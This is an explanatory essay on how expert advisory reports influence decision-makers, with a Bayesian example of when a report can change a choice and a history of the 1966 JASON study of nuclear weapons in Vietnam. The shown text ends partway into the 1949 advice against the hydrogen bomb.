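# How expert advisory reports on risky options reach decision-makers and shape their choices

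## What an advisory report is and how to tell whether it changed a decision

An advisory report is a technical assessment that experts write for a decision-maker, such as a president, a regulator, a company's board or its chief executive. The experts may recommend a course of action, but they do not make the decision. Governments have asked for such reports on nuclear weapons, airliners, reactors and medicines. More recently, AI companies have come to rely on evaluation reports, which describe tests of a model's capabilities, behaviour or safeguards, when they decide whether to release the model. In all these fields, the option under consideration could do serious harm, and the people who know most about that harm usually lack the authority to reject the option.

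Experts close off an option when they conclude that the decision-maker (the person or body with the authority to take or refuse it) should not take it, or not in its present form. If the decision-maker then refuses the option, the experts' report may not be the reason, because the decision-maker might have refused it anyway. The report's counterfactual influence is the difference between what the decision-maker decided and what they would have decided without the report. Nobody can observe what they would have decided without it, so the evidence of influence is always indirect.

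### From request to result

Advice has its full effect only after someone asks for a report, experts write it, someone delivers it, the decision-maker reads it and makes a choice, and other people carry out that choice.

Whoever asks for a report also frames the question, and a narrow enough question keeps the worst danger out of the answer. Some requests are a way to postpone a choice, since a minister can tell critics to wait for the study, while others come after the choice has been made. Martha Feldman and James March, who studied how organisations behave, described habits like these in a 1981 paper, *Information in Organizations as Signal and Symbol*. Eight to Late's *The unspoken life of information in organisations* (2012), a blog essay about the paper, quotes their observation that people in organisations "ask for reports and do not read them", and often act before the information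 they wanted has arrived.

The experts then have to write something usable. They may lack time or access to the evidence, or they may hedge so heavily that a busy reader cannot find the conclusion. They may also favor one side. Feldman and March pointed out that when rival groups all slant their evidence, a decision-maker would be unwise to take any of it at face value, which means that honest experts are distrusted too.

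Before a finished report reaches the decision-maker, deputies and assistants summarise it, soften it, or hold it back because they expect the boss to dislike it. In an essay that touches on why administrators collect data, Russell Shank remarked that staff forward less and less data because the people above them read and heed less and less of it. This is plausible, though Shank offered it as an observation and did not measure it.

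The United Nations secretariat produced 1,100 reports in 2024, 20% more than in 1990, according to Cyprus Mail's *UN report finds United Nations reports are not widely read* (2025). NDTV's *UN Report Reveals That United Nations Reports Are Not Widely Read* cites UN Secretary-General António Guterres as saying that the top 5% of reports are each downloaded more than 5,500 times, while one in five is downloaded fewer than 1,000 times. Guterres added that downloading a report does not necessarily mean reading it. For a risky decision, however, who reads a report matters more than how many people do, since a memorandum to a head of government may need only one reader.

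A decision-maker may read the whole report and still choose on other grounds, such as cost, an election or a rival's progress. *Between "Paralysis by Analysis" and "Extinction by Instinct"*, an article in the MIT Sloan Management Review, presents data suggesting that conflict and uncertainty lead people to produce more analysis, and that this analysis sometimes has limited effect on their decisions. If so, reports may be most common for the decisions they are least able to settle.

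The choice may also not be final. Officials can continue a cancelled project under another name, a company can resubmit a refused product with small changes, and a successor can reverse the decision.

Davies and Nutley (2015), in *Guidance in the Development of New Empirical Research*, warn against relying too heavily on a model in which one decision-maker starts with a question, looks for evidence, weighs it and applies it. Much advice reaches people indirectly, through drafts, meetings and conversations, and several people often share responsibility for a large decision. *Current Empirical Research on Evaluation Utilization*, a review of 65 studies from 1971 to 1985, likewise assumes that the influences on whether people use an evaluation are correlated and act together. The stages are still useful for identifying where a particular report failed, because a report that nobody opened needs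 a different remedy from one that its reader rejected.

### What "using" a report can mean

Saying that a leader used a report can mean different things. Carol Weiss's *The Many Meanings of Research Utilization* (1979) describes seven. For example, officials may find in a study the fact they need to solve a problem, partisans may cite research to support a position they already hold, and agencies may point to research in progress as a reason not to act. Ideas from research may also spread slowly, which Weiss called enlightenment. Researchers now commonly use three broader categories.

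Instrumental use is the textbook case, in which a report directly changes a specific decision. For example, a regulator plans to approve a drug, reads in a report that it damages the liver, and rejects it. Most people have this kind of use in mind when they ask whether anyone listened to a report.

In conceptual use, a report changes how people think about a problem without settling a particular decision. Officials may learn a new way to measure a danger, or develop a new worry, and act on it years later in a matter the experts never considered. Carrie Conaway, who has spent her career trying to connect research and policy, draws on a 1977 article by Weiss to argue that officials turn to research more often to understand a problem than to find its solution. Conaway thinks conceptual use is probably far more common than instrumental use. It is also much harder to date, because it doesn't happen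 at a single meeting.

Symbolic use means citing a report to justify or defend a decision reached on other grounds. Feldman and March explained this by pointing out that competent decision-makers are expected to gather information, so a large file of information reassures people that the choice was proper, whether or not anyone consulted it. This also helps to explain why organisations collect more information than they can read.

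In *The Political Functions of Expert Knowledge*, the political scientist Christina Boswell (2008) distinguishes two symbolic uses of expert knowledge. The first is the legitimizing function, in which an organisation shows that it consults experts in order to strengthen its standing and its claim to money or jurisdiction, as when a safety department holds an annual conference with scientists. The second is the substantiating function, in which an organisation uses expert authority to support a particular policy in a dispute, as when a minister cites a study during a debate.

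Boswell also tries to predict which use will prevail. Organisations that outsiders judge by results have a reason to use knowledge instrumentally, because bad knowledge will lead to bad results. Organisations that outsiders judge by what they announce and decide have more reason to display their expertise. Her example is the European Commission's department for immigration policy, which was far removed from the effects of its own proposals and had to keep defending its role against national governments. Expert knowledge is useful for supporting a position in a policy dispute when the two sides accept that evidence should settle it. It is less useful when everyone thinks that voters should decide.

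Boswell's signs for telling these uses apart are more useful to the historian. When an organisation uses research instrumentally, its decision-makers take a close interest in the findings, the research follows what the organisation has to deliver, and nobody is especially keen to publicise it. When an organisation wants legitimacy, its leaders have looser ties to the researchers and advertise the connection widely. When it wants backing for a position, senior officials care about the conclusions but little about the methods, and they publicise whatever suits them. These signs are only clues. Boswell chose a case in which symbolic use was especially likely, and described the study as a first check on whether the theory was plausible.

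Leaders can also use expert advice defensively. Boswell (2020) observed in *The return of the expert* that British ministers seemed to be treating scientific advice on Covid-19 as an insurance policy, so that they could blame it if things went wrong. A leader with that motive may follow a report exactly, in which case the report changes the decision, but for a reason that has little to do with its contents.

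### Where the leader starts

The effect of a report depends on what the leader already thinks of the option. It can be decisive for an undecided leader. The same report can be irrelevant to a leader who already agrees with the experts and would have done what they advise anyway, or to one who already wants the opposite.

A favourable report can make a leader much more confident that an option is safe without changing the decision. Suppose an option is worth taking if the chance that it is acceptably safe exceeds 50%, and experts reach the right verdict 80% of the time, whether the option is safe or not. A leader who initially puts the chance of safety at 10% receives a favourable report. Out of 100 such options, ten would be safe, and the experts would approve eight of them. Ninety would be unsafe, and the experts would wrongly approve 18. Eight of the 26 approved options, or about 31%, would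 therefore be safe. The report roughly triples the leader's estimate but leaves it well below 50%, so the leader refuses the option, as he or she would have done without the report.

If the leader instead starts with a 30% estimate that an option is safe, then out of 100 such options, the experts approve 24 of the 30 safe ones and 14 of the 70 unsafe ones. An approved option therefore has about a 63% chance of being safe (24 out of 38), so approval reverses the leader's decision.

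If *p* is the leader's starting estimate (the prior) of the chance that the option is safe, that chance becomes 0.8*p* / (0.8*p* + 0.2(1 − *p*)) after a favourable report and 0.2*p* / (0.2*p* + 0.8(1 − *p*)) after an adverse one.

| Chance of safety before the report | After a favourable report | After an adverse report | What the leader does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 31% | 3% | Refuses either way |
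| 30% | 63% | 10% | Takes the option only if the report is favourable |
| 70% | 90% | 37% | Refuses only if the report is adverse |
| 90% | 97% | 69% | Takes the option either way |

Solving for the points where the answer crosses 50% gives a window from 20% to 80%. One of the two possible verdicts would change the choice, but only inside this window. A report can change a choice only if some possible finding would, and one can check this before the experts start writing. A leader outside the window who requests a report probably wants it for another purpose, since neither verdict would change the decision.

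On these numbers, the leader in the bottom row has read the warning, given it the weight its accuracy deserves, and still thinks the option is more likely safe than not, though going ahead after a clear warning may look stubborn. If there is a fault, it is in the 90% or the 50%.

For a dangerous option, a sensible leader would demand more than 50% confidence that it is safe. If the bar rises to 90%, the window moves to between about 69% and 97%. A leader who was 95% confident of safety would then have to refuse after an adverse report, because their confidence would drop to about 83%, below the bar. An adverse report therefore has much more influence on a leader who needs to be nearly sure. Experts can also raise the bar by showing that the option would bring little benefit even if it were safe.

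A leader's trust in the experts matters as much as their accuracy. Suppose the leader starts out 70% confident that a project is safe, but believes that the experts dislike the whole project and would reject 60% of safe options along with 80% of unsafe ones. An adverse report then lowers the leader's confidence only to about 64%, and the project goes on. It would have fallen to 37% if the leader had thought the experts were even-handed.

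Real leaders rarely have such figures in mind, and they may not revise their views as the formula requires. But the example does show that a report can leave a decision unchanged even when the leader did not ignore it.

A report that doesn't change the decision can still have effects. Lower-level staff may stop drafting plans for an option once they know that respected experts have rejected it, so the leader never has to refuse it. People inside the government or company who agree with the report get arguments, figures and names to quote. A later leader who wants to revive the option has to answer a written objection, which is more awkward than answering a rumoured one. The report also stays in the files, where investigators may find it, which makes it harder for anyone to claim later that the danger was unknown.

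### Looking for influence afterwards

Timing is the easiest test. A report cannot have caused a decision that was made before it arrived, however often people cite it. But the decision may have been made weeks before its official date, and a draft or phone call may have reached the decision-maker long before the final report. Arriving before the decision is also, on its own, very weak evidence of influence.

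The leader's statements from before the report are better evidence of the starting position. Letters, diaries, minutes and budget requests can show whether he or she was leaning towards the option, against it, or neither. If a leader argued for an option in March, received an adverse report in April and dropped the option in May, the report is a good candidate for instrumental use. If the leader had instead been arguing against the option since January, the report probably supplied a justification. Private statements, when they survive, are more reliable than public ones, because leaders may publicly threaten things they don't intend to do.

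People's later actions also help show whether the report changed the decision, such as whether anyone cut the budget, cancelled the orders or rewrote the instructions. A decision that follows the report's specific conditions, including the odd and inconvenient ones, is stronger evidence of influence than one that matches only its yes or no, because a leader who was going to refuse anyway has little reason to adopt those conditions. If the option returned six months later under another name, any influence the report had was brief.

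Finally, someone may remember reading the report. Such testimony can establish that the report got past deputies to the decision-maker, which the files often cannot, but it is weak evidence of whether the report changed the decision. Authors have an interest in believing that they mattered, leaders like to remember having had reasons for their choices, and people who absorbed an idea years ago may sincerely think it was their own. If a leader doesn't mention a report, that proves little either, because leaders receive so many papers.

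None of these tests is enough on its own. A convincing case needs a report that arrived in time, a leader who was leaning the other way, and a change in what people did. Preferably it also has a witness with no stake in the answer, though few cases have all four.

### Why the known cases mislead

Historians see an unrepresentative sample of the cases that occurred. When a leader ignores a warning and disaster follows, investigators with legal powers search for every memorandum that predicted it. If the leader instead reads the warning and drops the option, there is no accident for a commission to investigate, and the report may sit in a classified archive or a company's files for decades. Boswell's signs have the same bias, because people who use a report instrumentally have no particular reason to advertise it.

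A hypothetical example shows how large the distortion could be. Experts write 100 adverse reports, and leaders heed 80 of them. Disaster follows in five of the 20 cases where leaders ignore the report, and all five become famous. Historians happen to find four of the 80 cases where leaders heeded it. Anyone who studies these nine known cases will find that leaders ignored the experts in five of them, or 56%, when the true figure is 20%.

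The same process makes experts look more accurate than they are. In the invented example, people forgot the 15 ignored warnings that came to nothing, so nearly every ignored warning on record looks correct. Errors in heeded warnings also go unnoticed, because once a leader refuses an option on expert advice, nobody finds out whether it would have been safe.

Symbolic use distorts the record in another direction. A leader who cites a report to defend a decision already made also publicizes the report, which makes it look more influential than it was. Some studies of drug advisory panels avoid most of the selection problem by counting every case, but no complete list of cases exists for weapons, spacecraft or unreleased AI models.

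## The 1966 study of nuclear weapons for the Vietnam War

In the summer of 1966, four American scientists set out to show the Pentagon that using nuclear weapons in Vietnam would be a mistake. The United States never used them there, and a defence analyst who worked alongside the four later concluded that their report had had "the desired effect". The case for this is weaker than it looks, because the Secretary of Defense had opposed the option for years and American commanders were planning nuclear strikes again within a year of the report's cover date.

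The four scientists, Freeman Dyson, Robert Gomer, Steven Weinberg and Courtenay Wright, belonged to JASON, a group of about forty academics who had met every summer since 1959 to work on problems for the Defense Department. The department's research agency funded the work as a block and officials briefed the members, but the members chose their own topics. In *An Insider's Account*, Seymour Deitchman recalled three topics for 1966: whether the bombing of North Vietnam was working, whether a barrier could stop men and supplies from moving south, and whether nuclear weapons could close the mountain passes on the supply route through Laos. Deitchman worked for the Institute for Defense Analyses, which gave JASON technical support, and had just spent two years at the Pentagon. He wrote the account nearly forty years later and warned readers not to trust his memory too far.

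Deitchman had often heard military planners say that "a few nukes" would close the Mu Gia pass for good. American aircraft bombed the area heavily, but the road ran along a steep hillside and was hard to hit, and the North Vietnamese quickly repaired any damage. *Nuclear Weapons & the Vietnam War* (Tannenwald, 2003), a political scientist's history of why American leaders did not use nuclear weapons, reports that Dyson heard a senior official suggest it might be good to "toss in a nuke from time to time" to keep the other side guessing. Dyson could not tell whether the official was joking. No official had given the scientists a specific plan to assess, so they were responding to casual remarks. Deitchman thought Robert McNamara, the Secretary of Defense, might have raised the question himself, but admitted this was speculation.

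### Why the scientists left morality out

Weinberg explained the group's reasoning in a commentary for the Nautilus Institute, a research organisation that obtained the report through a freedom of information request. The rumour appalled him. He thought using nuclear weapons would make a destructive war worse, set a terrible precedent, do little to win the war and invite nuclear attacks on American bases. This was his immediate reaction, before the scientists did their analysis.

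Weinberg, Dyson and their colleagues left ethics out of the study because raising it would have made them look partial. Weinberg also expected that any reader would consider himself just as capable of judging the ethics. Tannenwald quotes Dyson as saying that the study was written in a deliberately hard-boiled military style, to show that using nuclear weapons would be a disastrous mistake even for someone who cared only about winning.

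Weinberg insisted that the analysis was honest, but he admitted that its conclusions were "pretty much what we expected from the beginning". He would not have helped write the report if he had expected different ones. A general who knew this would have had some reason to discount the report's conclusions. But Weinberg and his co-authors set out their assumptions and much of their arithmetic, so a hostile reader could check the argument without trusting them.

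### The military argument

In *Tactical Nuclear Weapons in Southeast Asia*, Dyson, Gomer and colleagues (1967) considered only tactical use, which they defined as strikes on military targets inside the combat zone that spared civilians as far as practicable. The four men put a combined three months of work into the study and called almost all of their conclusions tentative.

The study's main objection to using nuclear weapons against troops was that American forces couldn't find the troops. In one military exercise, a reconnaissance plane flew eight sorties over targets that included an infantry company and a tank company, and detected none of them. A slower plane found 31% of the target items. North Vietnamese and Viet Cong soldiers moved in small groups under forest cover, so a bigger bomb would not have made them much easier to kill. Against troops in the open, canisters of small conventional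 bombs were better value than nuclear weapons.

Earlier war games had made nuclear weapons look far more effective. In two games at the RAND Corporation, the American side killed 33,000 enemy troops with 34 weapons and 140,000 with 208, or roughly 700 to 1,000 deaths per weapon. Games at the Research Analysis Corporation produced about 100 casualties per strike. Dyson and colleagues attributed most of the gap to how the enemy behaved in the games. The RAND players had sent 310,000 men through mountain passes within a few days, while the other players had let the enemy adapt. The scientists judged the RAND figures to be about ten times too high. They also noted that the games lasted days or weeks, while the real war would probably last years, and guessed that in a longer game the enemy would retreat into the forest and produce a stalemate.

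The supply routes looked like more promising targets. A few hundred large weapons could block every pass and trail from North Vietnam into Laos or China by blowing down the forest across them. But "a tree can only be blown down once", and after the enemy had cut a path through the trunks, further strikes would achieve little. The study's rough guess was that one man could clear ten feet of trail a day, since one foot seemed too low and 100 too high. At that rate, 50,000 men could clear about 95 miles a day and reopen a substantial fraction of the trails in a month or two. Unless the United States expected to win within a year, a delay of weeks or months would not decide the war.

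Radioactive fallout might have kept the routes closed for longer, so the scientists calculated how much would be needed. If bombs with a total fission yield of *Y* megatons spread fallout evenly along a front *L* miles wide, a man walking across two weeks later at three miles an hour would receive a dose of about 800*Y*/*L* rem, the unit of radiation dose used at the time. The depth of the contaminated strip does not affect the dose, because a deeper strip takes longer to cross but has thinner fallout. A man could absorb 40 rem without noticeable effects, so exceeding that dose would take at least one megaton for every 20 miles of front, renewed every two weeks. A 100-mile front would need 130 megatons a year.

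Even if the United States used 1,000 weapons a year on the barrier, each would need a fission yield of 130 kilotons. Explosions of that size send fallout to about 40,000 feet, where wind carries it away. People living 200 miles downwind would receive about 30 rem every two weeks. If the wind blew towards them half the time, their dose would reach about 400 rem in a year, which the authors considered a lethal threat. A barrier strong enough to stop soldiers would therefore force the United States to evacuate friendly civilians or kill hostile ones. Contaminating a single road would not work either, because the enemy could build a detour or cover the contaminated stretch with earth.

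The remaining option was a nuclear version of Rolling Thunder, the American air campaign against North Vietnam. A RAND study had equated one nuclear weapon with about 12 conventional sorties. American pilots had flown more than 28,000 sorties in a year that included a 37-day pause, so Dyson and colleagues estimated that a full nuclear campaign would use about 3,000 weapons a year. Even then, porters and bicycles would get some supplies through.

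The scientists accepted that nuclear weapons would be useful against some targets. Bridges and missile sites were good targets, and airfields were ideal, since nuclear strikes could quickly close the ten that North Vietnam still had in service. The scientists also saw no reason to doubt that American nuclear weapons could defeat a Chinese or North Vietnamese army that fought in large formations. This concession mattered because, as Tannenwald points out, American military leaders mainly expected to use nuclear weapons in a large ground war against China. The scientists ignored the actual war plans and concentrated on guerrillas, against whom nuclear use already seemed unlikely.

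### A nuclear reply and its political cost

About half of the report concerned what would happen if the enemy also obtained nuclear weapons. American forces in South Vietnam depended on 14 bases with about 70 target areas, each about two miles across and packed with men, aircraft or stores. Small enemy units could already approach almost any base on foot. According to Dyson and colleagues, a coordinated attack with about 100 ten-kiloton weapons fired from the perimeters would essentially destroy American fighting capability in Vietnam. A single weapon at each of three barracks areas might kill about 5,000 soldiers, as many as were then dying in a year of the war. China did not have enough weapons for a sustained campaign, but the Soviet Union did, and porters could bring 50 to 100 small ones down the Ho Chi Minh Trail within several months.

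Such an attack required weapons light enough to carry, and the scientists admitted that they knew very little about whether the Soviet Union had any. They reasoned from American designs and from what Soviet engineers could build. The Nautilus Institute's *Tactical Nuclear Weapons in 1966*, a later check on the report, found that the Soviet Union apparently had no portable nuclear weapons that year, and described the scientists as shadow-boxing with weapons they had imagined. It also acknowledged that nobody at the time could have known what the Soviets or Chinese might supply. Soviet bombers and missiles could still reach the bases, but using them would have meant open war with the United States, which made that kind of attack less likely.

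*Tactical Nuclear Weapons in Southeast Asia* promised to stay out of politics as much as possible, but it concluded that the political effects of using the weapons would be "uniformly bad and could be catastrophic". Using them would cross a threshold that everyone recognised, whether or not it was rational, and this might encourage other countries to acquire and use nuclear weapons. Japan might abandon its treaty obligations to the United States. Guerrillas elsewhere might try to get nuclear weapons, and a few would be enough to close the Panama Canal.

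Overall, the study concluded that its analysis confirmed "the generally held opinion" that nuclear weapons offered no decisive advantage in Southeast Asia. By this account, most informed readers already agreed. The study added a calculation to support a view that people had usually held by intuition.

### What reached McNamara

In Deitchman's account, the JASON members briefed one another on the last day of the summer study, in mid-August. About a week later, some of them briefed John McNaughton, the assistant secretary who helped McNamara develop the war strategy. They saw McNamara around September 1. He cut them off as they began and told them he had read the report and didn't need a briefing. He then opened it at pages he had marked and asked mainly about the barrier. Deitchman could not remember anyone mentioning nuclear weapons.

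Peter Hayes of the Nautilus Institute put the question to several participants in 2003, and Tannenwald collected other recollections, including McNamara's.

| Person | Position in 1966 | What he later remembered |
|---|---|---|
| Deitchman | Technical support for JASON | McNamara had read "the report" and asked about the barrier. He heard no more nuclear talk at the Pentagon that autumn |
| Robert McNamara | Secretary of Defense | No memory of the study or the briefing, though the briefing could have happened. He did not need the study but thought it might have been useful |
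| Harold Brown | Pentagon research director until about that time | No briefing on the report, and he was sure he would have remembered one. He agreed with the excerpts he had seen |
| Hal Lewis | Chairman of JASON | The nuclear study was no big deal, and the meeting with McNamara was a lunch about the barrier |
| Steven Weinberg | Co-author | Never learned whether the report had any effect, or whether anyone had seriously considered using the weapons |
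| Freeman Dyson | Co-author | Had no evidence that anyone had seriously considered using the weapons |

Some of these memories conflict less than they seem to. Deitchman thought Johnny Foster had already replaced Brown as research director, in which case Brown would have had no reason to attend. Lewis told Hayes to defer to Deitchman's memory. Deitchman thought Lewis's was probably better, and that Lewis might have been at a different meeting. But nobody on the list remembered discussing the nuclear study with McNamara, so their testimony does not establish that it even reached him.

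The documents make it less certain what McNamara had read. The printed nuclear report is dated March 1967, about six months after the meeting. A footnote cites the August 19, 1966, issue of *Science*, so work on the text was still under way at about the time the summer study ended. The Institute for Defense Analyses also issued the two studies separately, the barrier study as report S-255 and the nuclear study as S-266. McNamara may have had a draft of everything, a summary, or only the barrier report. Deitchman assumed that McNamara had read the nuclear study and had no questions because he accepted it, but the lack of questions could also mean that the study wasn't in the file.

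### The bombing and barrier studies

The other two studies from that summer, which went to the same two officials, give some idea of when the officials acted on JASON's advice.

The bombing study found that the Rolling Thunder campaign was not achieving what its planners intended. Deitchman contributed a short paper arguing that the wider strategy of wearing the enemy down could not succeed, because the North Vietnamese and Viet Cong started most of the fighting and could keep their losses in line with the number of young men they recruited. McNaughton was unhappy with the result and complained that the figures for enemy casualties and infiltration were too uncertain to show whether he had a winning strategy. Deitchman thought McNaughton treated this as a failure of the study rather than a reason to rethink the strategy. The campaign continued into 1968.

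McNaughton had a point about the data, but he put the whole burden of proof on the critics. Because bombing was already under way, uncertainty favoured continuing it. The burden for nuclear weapons fell on anyone who wanted to use them, since they had to persuade a reluctant president. Similar doubts about the evidence would have counted against a nuclear strike, even if JASON had written nothing.

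The barrier study offered McNamara a new scheme, which Deitchman and five JASON members had sketched in one afternoon at a preliminary meeting that spring. Sensors would detect people and vehicles on the trails, and aircraft would attack them. McNamara told the scientists that neither the spending on bombing nor the research on all-weather bombing seemed to be producing results. On September 6 he joined several of them at a house on Cape Cod, where they discussed how the North Vietnamese might defeat the barrier. The scientists told him it had about one chance in twenty of working, and he decided to risk it.

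A leader who demanded better-than-even odds would have refused the barrier. McNamara evidently set a much lower threshold for it, probably because a failed sensor system would waste money without starting a larger war, and because he had lost faith in the alternative. Of the three studies, the barrier study had the clearest instrumental use. He marked its pages, questioned the scientists, travelled to hear the objections, and then ordered a system that did not exist before the scientists proposed it. He seems to have shared their doubts about the bombing, but he had reached them at least partly by watching the campaign, which went on anyway. The nuclear study supported only a continued refusal to use nuclear weapons, so even his complete agreement would have left little trace.

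### Whether the report ended the nuclear talk

When Deitchman returned to work at the Pentagon in the autumn of 1966, he heard no talk of using nuclear weapons in Vietnam. He inferred that McNamara had either stopped the talk or refused to consider the idea until people dropped it. When Hayes asked him about this, Deitchman said he could speak only for what he himself was hearing.

McNamara's earlier record suggests that he did not need persuading. In February 1961, two weeks after taking office, he was horrified by a briefing on the existing plan for nuclear war, which called for an all-out first strike even if the Soviet Union had used no nuclear weapons. According to Tannenwald, policy documents that McNamara sent to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff soon afterwards made clear that he thought the United States should never strike first with nuclear weapons. He later said that he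 had privately given Presidents Kennedy and Johnson the same advice and that both had agreed. At a meeting in November 1964, he said that he could not imagine a case in which the government would consider nuclear weapons for Vietnam. The 1961 documents and the 1964 meeting are the strongest evidence because they predate the study.

Some evidence points the other way. In April 1965, McNamara told reporters, on condition that they not name him, that inhibitions about using nuclear weapons were "NOT overwhelming", though he found their use inconceivable in the circumstances of the time. When this caused an uproar, he announced that there was no military requirement for nuclear weapons. Tannenwald reads the remark as a bluff meant to frighten Hanoi and Moscow, which fits McNamara's private statements better than a literal reading does.

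President Johnson was at least as reluctant. In a campaign speech in 1964 he declared that there was "no such thing as a conventional nuclear weapon". He was running against Barry Goldwater, who had suggested using small nuclear weapons in Vietnam, but Johnson's advisers later testified that he had privately ruled out first use except perhaps against an overwhelming Soviet attack in Europe. McGeorge Bundy, his national security adviser, believed that McNamara and Secretary of State Dean Rusk would have resigned if Johnson had asked for a decision to use nuclear weapons in Vietnam. George Ball, the undersecretary of state, had made the political case against nuclear use in a long memorandum in October 1964, almost two years before the JASON scientists met.

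Tannenwald attributes this reluctance to a taboo, a shared belief that using nuclear weapons first was unacceptable. She cites Samuel Cohen, a RAND weapons physicist who wanted to use small nuclear weapons against the Viet Cong. In 1965 he described a series of hypothetical devices to State Department planners. One was a giant cannon that would use nuclear explosions to fire conventional weapons hundreds of miles. The explosions could take place inside the United States, and only the conventional effects would reach the battlefield. The planners still objected unanimously. Cohen concluded that they opposed setting off any nuclear explosive in war, wherever it happened and whatever it hit.

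If Cohen was right about his audience, the JASON calculations would not have mattered to such officials, who would have refused even a weapon that worked perfectly. The warning about enemy retaliation may have mattered little to them either, since Bundy recalled that fear of a Soviet or Chinese nuclear reply had very little to do with the restraint. The taboo is harder to separate from prudence in Johnson's case, because he also feared a wider war with China and the Soviet Union. Either reason would have kept an expert report from changing his decision.

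The report might still have influenced people who lacked these convictions, particularly in the military. Tannenwald suggests that McNamara and McNaughton may have agreed to the study because it would help them show others that using nuclear weapons was a bad idea. That would be a symbolic use of the study. But she also reports, citing Deitchman, that nobody circulated the report after the briefings, so it was unlikely to persuade officers who hadn't seen it. The outside world learned only the title and the authors' names, which, to Weinberg's regret, led some people to suspect JASON of helping to plan nuclear attacks.

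The generals also kept raising the option. In May 1967, two months after the date on the report, the Joint Chiefs told McNamara that widening the war might involve "quite possibly, the use of nuclear weapons in southern China". In September, a White House aide listed ways to speed up the war, including using low-yield nuclear weapons to turn part of North Vietnam into a wasteland, though he marked that idea "virtually unthinkable".

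### Khe Sanh and Fracture Jaw

In January 1968, 15,000 to 20,000 North Vietnamese troops surrounded about 6,000 American Marines at Khe Sanh, near the Laotian border. Johnson feared a repeat of Dien Bien Phu, the 1954 siege that had ended in France's defeat in Vietnam. On January 31, Robert Ginsburgh, a military aide at the White House, warned General Earle Wheeler, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, that if the position became desperate, people would raise the question of tactical nuclear weapons. The next day Wheeler asked the commanders in the Pacific whether the area had suitable nuclear targets and what the main arguments were for and against using the weapons.

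In *How Close Did the United States Actually Get to Using Nuclear Weapons*, Milonopoulos (2018) used declassified cables to reconstruct what followed. Admiral Ulysses Sharp, who commanded American forces in the Pacific, replied that planning was already "well underway". A group in Okinawa was working out the details in great secrecy under the codename Fracture Jaw. Sharp thought the weapons were very unlikely to be used but that it was prudent to have a plan. General William Westmoreland, the commander in Vietnam, told Washington that he should not need nuclear weapons at present, but that if the situation changed dramatically, nuclear weapons or chemical agents would be candidates for use against "massed forces".

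Wheeler was asking much the same question that Dyson and his colleagues had answered the year before, but nobody mentions their report in the exchanges that Milonopoulos and Tannenwald quote. Milonopoulos concludes that neither the report nor a pessimistic CIA memorandum from 1966 seems to have discouraged the planners much. Even a commander who had read the report might not have seen it as a great obstacle, because it mostly discussed small groups on forest trails. An army gathered around a base was much closer to the concentrated targets against which the scientists had conceded that nuclear weapons could be effective.

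The planners may also have been protecting themselves. Hayes, drawing on memoranda from the time, told Deitchman that the study was done partly so that, if Khe Sanh fell, the administration would not be criticized for failing to examine the nuclear option.

Johnson seems to have learned on February 2 that someone had raised the issue, when Walt Rostow, who had succeeded Bundy as national security adviser, urged him to tell Wheeler to keep the Joint Chiefs from asking for nuclear weapons. Rostow apologised the next day for letting Ginsburgh discuss the matter with Wheeler. The cables show that the work continued for more than a week, although in Tannenwald's earlier account Washington stopped it almost at once. On February 7 Sharp called the Okinawa group's plan conceptually sound, and on February 10 Westmoreland approved his part of it. Within hours, Wheeler told Sharp not to forward any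 plans unless the Joint Chiefs asked for them or a critical situation arose. On February 12, Sharp ordered Westmoreland to stop all planning and make sure nobody disclosed it.

Publicity appears to have forced the change. On February 9, Senator Eugene McCarthy, who was challenging Johnson for the Democratic nomination, said in an interview that he knew of demands for tactical nuclear weapons in Vietnam. The chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee asked Rusk in a letter that day why nuclear specialists had recently visited South Vietnam. Tom Johnson, a presidential aide, remembered that the president was extraordinarily upset to learn how far the planning had gone and forcefully sent word to shut it down. Bowden, in *There's More to the Story of LBJ's Contemplation of Nuking Vietnam*, thinks the horrified public response was almost certainly a factor, along with the president's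 fear of bringing China into the war.

According to Tannenwald, the visiting specialists had gone to study the electronic barrier that McNamara had adopted after JASON's 1966 proposal, and had nothing to do with nuclear planning. The barrier study may therefore have accidentally helped stop Fracture Jaw, because it led to the visit that fed the rumours. It may also have reduced the demand for nuclear weapons. Deitchman maintained that sensors from the barrier, placed around Khe Sanh, helped the artillery find enemy positions and were very important in ending the siege. He had helped design the system and bring it there, so he was not a neutral judge of its value.

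Johnson also made sure that Westmoreland had enough conventional firepower to hold the base at Khe Sanh without asking for nuclear weapons. B-52 bombers dropped more than 100,000 tons of explosives on a battlefield of about five square miles, and the base held. No commander ever sent Johnson a request to use nuclear weapons there.

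## The 1949 advice against building the hydrogen bomb

In October 1949, nearly seventeen years before the JASON study, the General Advisory Committee (1949), a group of scientists advising the U.S. Atomic Energy Commission, opposed an all-out effort to build the hydrogen bomb, then called the Super. The Commission's chairman attached the committee's report to his own memorandum to President Harry Truman in early November, so deputies did not keep it from him. On January 31, 1950, Truman ordered the work to go ahead.

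### What the Commission asked

Five commissioners, chaired by David Lilienthal, ran the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency in charge of American nuclear weapons. Congress had provided for the General Advisory Committee in 1946 to give the Commission scientific and technical advice. The president appointed its nine members, who had all led major wartime projects. J. Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, chaired the committee. The other members included James Conant, the president of Harvard, and the physicists Enrico Fermi and I. I. Rabi.

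On September 23, 1949, Truman (1949) announced that an atomic explosion had occurred in the Soviet Union. Herbert York, a physicist who had directed one of the country's two nuclear weapons laboratories, writes in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* (1975) that most of the proposed responses extended existing work, such as producing more atomic bombs. But a group that included the physicists Edward Teller and Ernest Lawrence, the commissioner Lewis Strauss and Senator Brien McMahon wanted the hydrogen bomb, then called the Super, as fast as possible.

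The Commission called a special meeting of its advisers and asked them whether it was doing everything it should for the country's defence, "whether the nation would use such a weapon if it could be built", and what the Super would be worth compared with existing bombs. Physicists had no special expertise on the second question.

The committee met on October 29 and 30, without Glenn Seaborg, who was in Europe. It heard from General Omar Bradley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and George Kennan of the State Department, among others. The first part of its report called for studies of how to produce more bomb material and for more work on battlefield atomic weapons. It also supported "boosted" bombs, in which a little fusion fuel makes an ordinary atomic explosion more efficient. York points out that the Super was the only nuclear weapon the committee opposed. Production of bomb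 material later rose substantially, so the government followed the committee's advice where the committee wanted more weapons.

### The technical case

An ordinary atomic bomb gets its energy from fission, the splitting of heavy nuclei. The Super would use a fission bomb to heat deuterium, a cheap form of hydrogen, until its nuclei fused. Once a design could ignite deuterium, adding more of it would make the explosion bigger, limited only by what an aircraft or ship could carry.

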